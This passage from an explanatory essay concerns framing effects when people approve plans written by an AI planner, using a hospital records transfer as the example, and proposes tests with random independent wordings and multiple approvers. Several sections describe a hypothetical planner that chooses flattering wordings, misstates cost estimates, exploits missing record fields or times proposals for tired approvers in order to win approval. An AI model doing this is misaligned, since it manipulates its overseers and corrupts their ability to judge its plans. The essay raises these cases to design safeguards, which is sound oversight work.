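A critic can reply that the two phrases aren't equivalent, because "welfare" calls to mind particular programmes that people may dislike for good reasons. James Druckman (2004) ran experiments that did use equivalent wordings, and found that framing effects shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when people heard the opposing wording or discussed the problem with others who had read it. Voters often hear both sides during a political campaign, but an approver who reads a single proposal from a single planner does not.

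An opinion poll is only evidence of what the public wants. If its majority depends on the wording, a government that acts on the poll can't claim to be carrying out a settled public will. A referendum also authorises a decision, and its result can stand even if another question would have produced a different one. Its authority then depends heavily on a fair procedure for choosing the question. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union, for example, the government proposed asking whether the country should "remain a member", with the answers yes and no. The Electoral Commission, an independent regulator, tested the question with voters and recommended that it also mention the option to leave, because some people saw the original as biased. Parliament accepted the change.

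### Whether framing makes moral intuitions unreliable

Moral intuitions cannot authorise an act, because finding an act acceptable does not make it right. If they matter to moral philosophy, they matter as evidence. In 1996, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill asked students about cases such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The students agreed more strongly with an action when its description mentioned the people who would be saved than when it mentioned the people who would die.

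In *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued from such findings that nobody is justified in trusting a moral intuition without independent support. He reasoned that opposite verdicts on the same facts can't both be correct, and that many moral intuitions vary with wording or with the order of the cases.

The argument makes incomplete preferences a weaker excuse for a changed answer. A head of records can lack a preference about 300 records without being mistaken, because the matter depends on what she values. But if an act is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, a person who approves it in one wording and condemns it in another must be wrong in one of those answers.

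How damaging this is depends on how often it happens. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), Joanna Demaree-Cotton pointed out that a statistically significant framing effect may involve only a small share of judgments. She estimated from the differences between groups in published experiments that framing left about 80% of moral intuitions unchanged. The meta-analysis of moral judgments mentioned earlier found an average effect of similar size, which would correspond to a gap of about 22 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, such as 61% against 39%.

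The estimate that 80% of judgments don't depend on the wording could be too high, because people who flip in opposite directions cancel out when groups are compared. But a flip makes only one of a person's two answers wrong. If 20% of judgments depend on the wording and each wording is equally common, framing alone guarantees that 10% of all judgments are wrong. The other 80% could still be wrong in every wording, as stable intuitions in favour of slavery once were.

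Demaree-Cotton's estimate therefore weakens the charge that framing makes moral intuitions unreliable, but does not show that they are reliable. Philosophers also cannot assume that their training protects them from framing. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that wording and order influenced professional philosophers about as much as other academics, even when the researchers asked participants to stop and consider how they might have answered a different version of the case.

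## Running the test where an AI writes the proposals

An AI planner that writes its own proposals decides both what a plan does and how it is described to the approver. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that AI-written text can change people's opinions and stated choices. Most of these experiments changed the content along with the wording, so they can't show the effect of wording alone.

### Experiments on AI-written text

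The largest effect comes from product reviews. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had 70 people read either original reviews or summaries by language models. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for the originals. But according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive. A summary that makes a bad review sound good is not equivalent to it. Such extreme changes were also unusual. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral.

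*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the wording. Participants read about events such as the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either on Wikipedia or in summaries that the language model GPT-4o wrote neutrally, with a liberal slant or with a conservative one. According to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, every AI summary was factually accurate, and only framing, tone and emphasis changed. Opinions still shifted, though the senior author called the effects modest in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*. Two accurate summaries can leave out different facts, so these texts may not have been equivalent either.

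Other studies tested whole arguments. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which persuasive messages from language models changed people's attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax. Hwang and colleagues complain that research on how language models decide tends to confuse framing with persuasion and with changes of fact, and the same complaint applies to much of this research on people.

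AI-written text may also affect opinions more than actions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without advice. They judged the chatbots more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. An approval that commits the approver's staff to 50 hours of work may be more like a donation than a survey opinion.

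The cleanest test of wording used descriptions of an AI system, rather than descriptions written by one. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 students to classify tissue samples with advice from a fictitious AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. One group first read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. While the AI was helping them, students misclassified 13% of the samples with bad advice in the first group, 20% in the second and 29% in the third.

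Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors protects people better than stressing accuracy. Their data support this only weakly, because the direct comparison between the two wordings was not significant (a 7-point difference, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −5 to 19 points). They cite two earlier experiments on the same pair of descriptions, and only one found a difference.

No published trial appears to have shown approvers an AI system's plan in randomly chosen equivalent wordings, so an organisation that wants to know whether its planner's wording sways its approvers will have to run the test itself. The closest trial is *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), in which people chose between plans for repairing harm after an AI agent's actions. They preferred fast, focused plans, but the plans differed in content.

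### The procedure

In the hospital, the test could run like this:

1. *The planner files a structured record* of what the plan does, such as exactly 300 records to re-enter and 50 hours of staff time. The hospital chooses the fields in advance, so the planner can't drop an awkward one.
2. *An independent writer turns the record into several wordings.* The writer can be a person, a template or another language model. It doesn't see the planner's own description and gains nothing from approvals.
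3. *A checker compares each wording with the record*, line by line in both directions, as described earlier.
4. *Software draws one wording at random*, after the planner has filed the record and can no longer change the plan.
5. *The log stores the wording next to the answer*, with the date and the approver.
6. *A random sample of plans goes to a second approver*, usually in a different wording. She doesn't see the first answer.
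7. *Some proposals describe altered plans*, such as one with 3,000 records to re-enter. Software stops these from running, whatever the approver says.

A summary can be slanted even when nothing is being sold. Alessa and colleagues found that the summaries written by the models they tested changed the tone of the original in about 26% of cases. The researchers tried 18 remedies, and none worked for every model and task. For routine plans, a fixed template with blanks for the numbers is safer than new prose each time, because people need to check the template only once.

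Two approvers can also disagree for reasons unrelated to wording, such as only one of them having idle typists. Some of the second readings should therefore use the *same* wording as the first. The disagreement in those readings gives a baseline to subtract, much as retest disagreement does for a single approver.

The hospital could show approvers the record itself instead of prose. Research on language models makes this look promising. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), models advising on high-stakes decisions changed their recommendation between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32% of cases when the same probabilities were described as gains or as losses. Putting the probabilities into one standard form cut such changes from 34% to 7% in a comparison with matched repeats. People may not respond in the same way, and the order of rows in a table could still influence them, as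 the order of clauses in a sentence can. The observer can test this by including the bare record as one of the wordings in the draw.

### Measuring the planner's influence through words

The planner's own description can go into the draw too. Suppose the planner describes each of 1,000 plans before it knows which descriptions approvers will see. Software then picks 200 plans at random to send out in the planner's words and sends the other 800 in independent wordings. Approvers accept 168 of the 200 (84%) and 560 of the 800 (70%). Because the assignment was random, the 14-point gap measures how much the planner's writing raises approval (95% confidence interval: 8 to 20 points).

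Some of that gap could come from facts the planner added or left out. The observer should run each of the planner's descriptions through the equivalence check and report two gaps, one for descriptions that pass and one for those that fail. Discarding the descriptions that fail would hide some of the influence the test is meant to find.

A small average gap can also hide serious influence. The planner that used the favourable sentence only for plans the head of records would dislike won approval for 65% of its plans, compared with 60% when a coin toss decided the wording. But its choice of wording lowered the likelihood ratio of her approval from 1.67 to 0.86.

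Altered plans can expose this. The observer gives the planner the record of a plan, altered to break a limit the approver has stated, and asks the planner to describe it. This approver accepts unwanted plans 70% of the time when the planner writes the description and 45% of the time when the description is chosen at random. The comparison works only if the planner treats the altered record as real, and a capable planner may notice something odd about it.

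A gap can appear without manipulation. If the planner writes more clearly, approvers may accept more good plans because they understand them better. In that case, they should approve altered plans no more often than before.

### How many approvals to require

The observer also has to decide which answers are enough for a plan to go ahead. The possible rules can be compared using the invented rates from earlier. With the favourable wording, approvers accept 90% of the plans they want and 70% of those they don't. With the unfavourable wording, they accept 60% and 20%. For rules with two approvers, the comparison assumes that both want the plan or neither does, and that their answers are otherwise independent.

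| Rule | Wanted plans that pass | Unwanted plans that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver, random wording | 75% | 45% | 1.67 |
| One approver, unfavourable wording | 60% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Two approvers, both read the favourable wording | 81% | 49% | 1.65 |
| Two approvers, different wordings | 54% | 14% | 3.9 |
| Different wordings, and a third approver with a random wording settles disagreements | 86% | 42% | 2.0 |
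| Different wordings, and a careful reviewer settles disagreements | 90% | 30% | 3.0 |

A second approval adds little if both people read the planner's preferred wording. The likelihood ratios of independent answers multiply, so two approvals of that wording have a ratio of 1.29 × 1.29, or about 1.65, slightly less than a single approval of a random wording. If one person reads the preferred wording and the other reads the unfavourable one, two approvals have a ratio of 1.29 × 3, or about 3.9.

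Most of the 3.9 comes from the person who read the unfavourable wording, and a single approver who reads that wording is enough to reach 3.0. But the hospital may not know in advance which wording is unfavourable, and it could differ from plan to plan. If the hospital requires approval under both wordings, it doesn't have to guess.

The drawback is that only 54% of wanted plans pass. Escalating disagreements to a third person can recover many of the rest, but the two approvers disagree on 42% of wanted plans and 62% of unwanted ones. If half the plans are wanted, 52% need a third review. The result depends heavily on who does it. The careful reviewer in the last row sees the record and both wordings, and she approves 85% of the wanted plans that reach her and 25% of the unwanted ones. An ordinary third approver approves so many unwanted plans that the likelihood ratio falls to 2.0.

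Real approvers won't be fully independent. If both skim the first line, or if every wording leaves out the same fact, they will make the same mistakes and their joint approval will be weaker evidence. Showing both wordings to one person makes this problem worse. In the earlier example where the head of records' answers were fixed, she approved both wordings for 60% of wanted plans and 20% of unwanted ones. Her double approval therefore had a ratio of 3.0, no better than her approval of the unfavourable wording alone.

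### The unambiguous choice relation

Welfare economics offers a justification for requiring a yes under every wording. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) wanted to judge what is better for a person whose choices conflict, without guessing at her true objectives. They describe each decision as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that someone judging her welfare should ignore. Their examples include the default and how the alternatives are presented. Roughly, option *x* is *unambiguously chosen* over option *y*, written *x P\* y*, if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

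A proposal offers a choice between the plan and leaving things as they are. If the head of records gives the same answer under every wording, she unambiguously chooses one option over the other. If her answer changes with the wording, Bernheim and Rangel's relation doesn't rank the two, and they accept that ambiguity. They show that, of all the criteria that never overrule a person's choices, theirs settles the most comparisons.

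They also suggest telling wording from content by imagining that someone else makes the decision for her. If the choice is between giving her a red car and a green one, that person can sensibly ask which she would choose, because the colour stays the same whoever chooses. If a deputy decided for the head of records, her staff would still have to type in 300 records, but she would not read the sentence, so the typing is part of the plan and the sentence is an ancillary condition.

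Bernheim and Rangel treat choices as worth respecting in themselves, not as evidence of underlying preferences. Their relation therefore applies even to an approver who forms her preferences as she chooses, for whom the likelihood ratios above have no meaning. But using it also means respecting a consistent choice that she would regret if she knew more.

The hospital's rule goes further than the relation by treating a flip as a refusal. That needs a separate reason, such as the old system being safe for another year. If the old system is about to fail, blocking the transfer whenever she flips protects nobody. Escalation stays closer to Bernheim and Rangel because it treats a flip as leaving the question open.

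"Never" is also a strict requirement. An approver who accepts a plan 95% of the time under each of four wordings will accept it under all four only 81% of the time, if her answers are independent. Adding wordings can only reduce the number of plans with a clear answer, and a single confusing wording could leave none. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, but they want a rigorous justification for each exclusion, and a wording's failure in the equivalence check would be a good one.

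Strictly, the relation applies to one person who sees every wording. If two approvers each approve a different wording, their answers don't show whether either would have approved both.

Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how often the relation gives a clear answer, using 102 students' choices from menus of payment plans and ten years of grocery purchases by 1,190 single-person households. Among people whose choices conflicted, the relation narrowed each decision to an average of 1.32 options for the students and 1.33 for the households, where 1 would mean a single best option. They conclude that the relation usually leaves little ambiguity. But for about a fifth of the households it contained a cycle, so it could not always pick out a best option.

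Neither data set varied the wording. An average of 1.3 is also less impressive when there are only two options, because it means that the relation doesn't rank them 30% of the time, as in the invented test where one approver flipped on 60 of 200 plans. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment with the disease problem, the relation would not have ranked the two programmes for the 28% of students who switched.

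### Which plans deserve a second reading

If the approvers want 500 of 1,000 plans, requiring approval under both wordings, instead of under one chosen at random, blocks 155 more unwanted plans but also 105 more wanted ones. If they want 900, the same change blocks only 31 more unwanted plans and 189 more wanted ones. It is then worthwhile only if letting an unwanted plan through is at least six times as bad as blocking a wanted one, even before counting the extra reading time.

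Permanently deleting the old system's records could easily meet that standard, but renaming some folders would not. For plans that staff can reverse without much effort, one randomly chosen wording is enough, though perhaps one plan in twenty should get a second reading so that the observer can keep measuring. More readings also cause more approval fatigue, which could destroy more information than the second wording adds.

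The hospital can save readings by asking the second approver only after the first says yes. If the first wording is chosen at random, the first approver accepts 600 of the 1,000 plans, so the rule takes 1,600 readings instead of 2,000. The second approver will soon realise that a colleague has accepted every plan she sees, and may become less careful. Mixing in some plans that the first approver refused reduces this problem.

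### Language models as trial readers

Reading takes people's time, so an observer may want to test new wordings on language models first. Models are a poor guide to the size of a framing effect in people, because framing effects in models range from almost nothing to larger than any in the human studies described so far.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models read about a risky choice, opened a few cards with further information, and picked either a safe option or a gamble. Two of the six kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points in their choices between the gain and loss wordings. The paper cites a finding by Ge and colleagues that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are largely insensitive to such wording.

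Loss wording can shift a model in the opposite direction from people. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on an original framing problem and an edited version. Jev chose the certain option in nearly every case under both wordings. But in the edited version, the loss wording lowered the probability it gave the risky option by about 11 points on average, whereas people usually take more risks when options are described as losses.

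Other cues produce similar mismatches. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which AI agents reacted much more strongly than people to small changes in presentation. *Generics in science communication* asked laypeople, scientists and two language models how broadly scientific claims applied when phrased in generic, past-tense or hedged form, and found that the groups interpreted them differently.

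A model with no framing effect would therefore approve a wording that sways people, and a model with a 66-point gap would flag wordings that don't. Before relying on any model, the observer should check that it correctly ranks wordings whose effects on people are known. Even then, people should read the final versions.

Models are more useful for finding errors in a text, such as a missing total, but the observer has to phrase the questions carefully. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models about the same facts in many phrasings, across law, finance, medicine and robotics. Models with good average accuracy often failed to answer every version of a question correctly. In one example, a model said yes when asked whether a legal problem was a "courts" question, and also said yes when asked whether it was correct that it was *not* one. A model that checks wordings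 should therefore be asked each question in both a positive and a negative form ("Does the text say who re-enters the records?" and "Does the text leave out who re-enters the records?"), and a person should look at any wording for which its answers conflict.

### A planner that learns from approvals

A company may train its planner on the approvals it collects. Wen and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that this kind of training can make wrong answers more convincing without making more answers right. With random, independent wordings, the planner doesn't control the sentences, but training will still favour other ways of raising approval through the parts of the process it does control.

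An AI planner controls both the record and the plan. It might learn to write "exactly 300" when its own estimate runs from 300 to 400. Or suppose the record has a field for manual typing but none for later corrections. The planner could then propose an automatic transfer of all 10,000 records that garbles 400 of them, and every faithful wording would make that plan look better than the original. It could even learn to file its worst plans late on Friday, when approvers are tired.

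The hospital can limit each of these. It can compare records with what happened after the plans ran, add a field when staff find a cost the record missed, and release proposals to approvers at random times. It can also count a plan as a success in training only if approvers accept it in both wordings. In the example above, this rule raises the likelihood ratio of the approvals the planner learns from to 3.9, from 1.29 when approvers see only the favourable sentence. The rule won't help with influence that both wordings share, such as an omitted fact, because training would still reward it.

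The gap between the planner's wording and the independent wordings should stay out of the training signal. A planner rewarded for a small gap could learn to imitate the independent writer and influence approvers through the record instead. The gap would then shrink but no longer be a useful measure.

### What to tell approvers

It is easy to tell approvers that software picks the wording. Altered plans are harder to disclose, because marking them would spoil the check. The usual compromise is to give approvers a general notice in advance that some proposals are checks and won't be carried out even if approved.

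Such a notice may make people more careful. In a second experiment by Vicente and Matute, a general warning about AI errors and biases made participants less likely to pick up the AI's bias. If the notice appeared only during a test, approvers would look more careful than they usually are. A permanent notice on every proposal avoids this. The notice won't fully protect approvers, though. In a third experiment, the warning helped somewhat, but people assisted by the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

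Telling approvers that an AI wrote the proposal probably does less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans received an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

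Approvers also have their own reason to know about the test. A flip rate partly reflects how a person does her job, and a manager could use it against her. The hospital should tell them who will see their individual results, and it may have further duties under employment law or research-ethics rules. If the purpose is to judge the planner, the observer can report only group results, without names.

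### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, including many that employers use to select job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse what it does. A planner that only schedules the transfer of hospital records would probably not count as high-risk.

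The article does not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

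Article 14 doesn't require a test of whether approval changes with the wording, or any other measure of how much information an approval carries. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. Mitchell and colleagues find that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. A provider could still use the results of a wording test as evidence that overseers interpret its system's outputs correctly.

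The article's provision on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database, comes closest to the rules compared above. With exceptions for some police and border uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The article does not require the two people to see different descriptions of the match. With the invented rates used here, the likelihood ratio is 1.65 when both people read the same favourable description and 3.9 when they read different ones.
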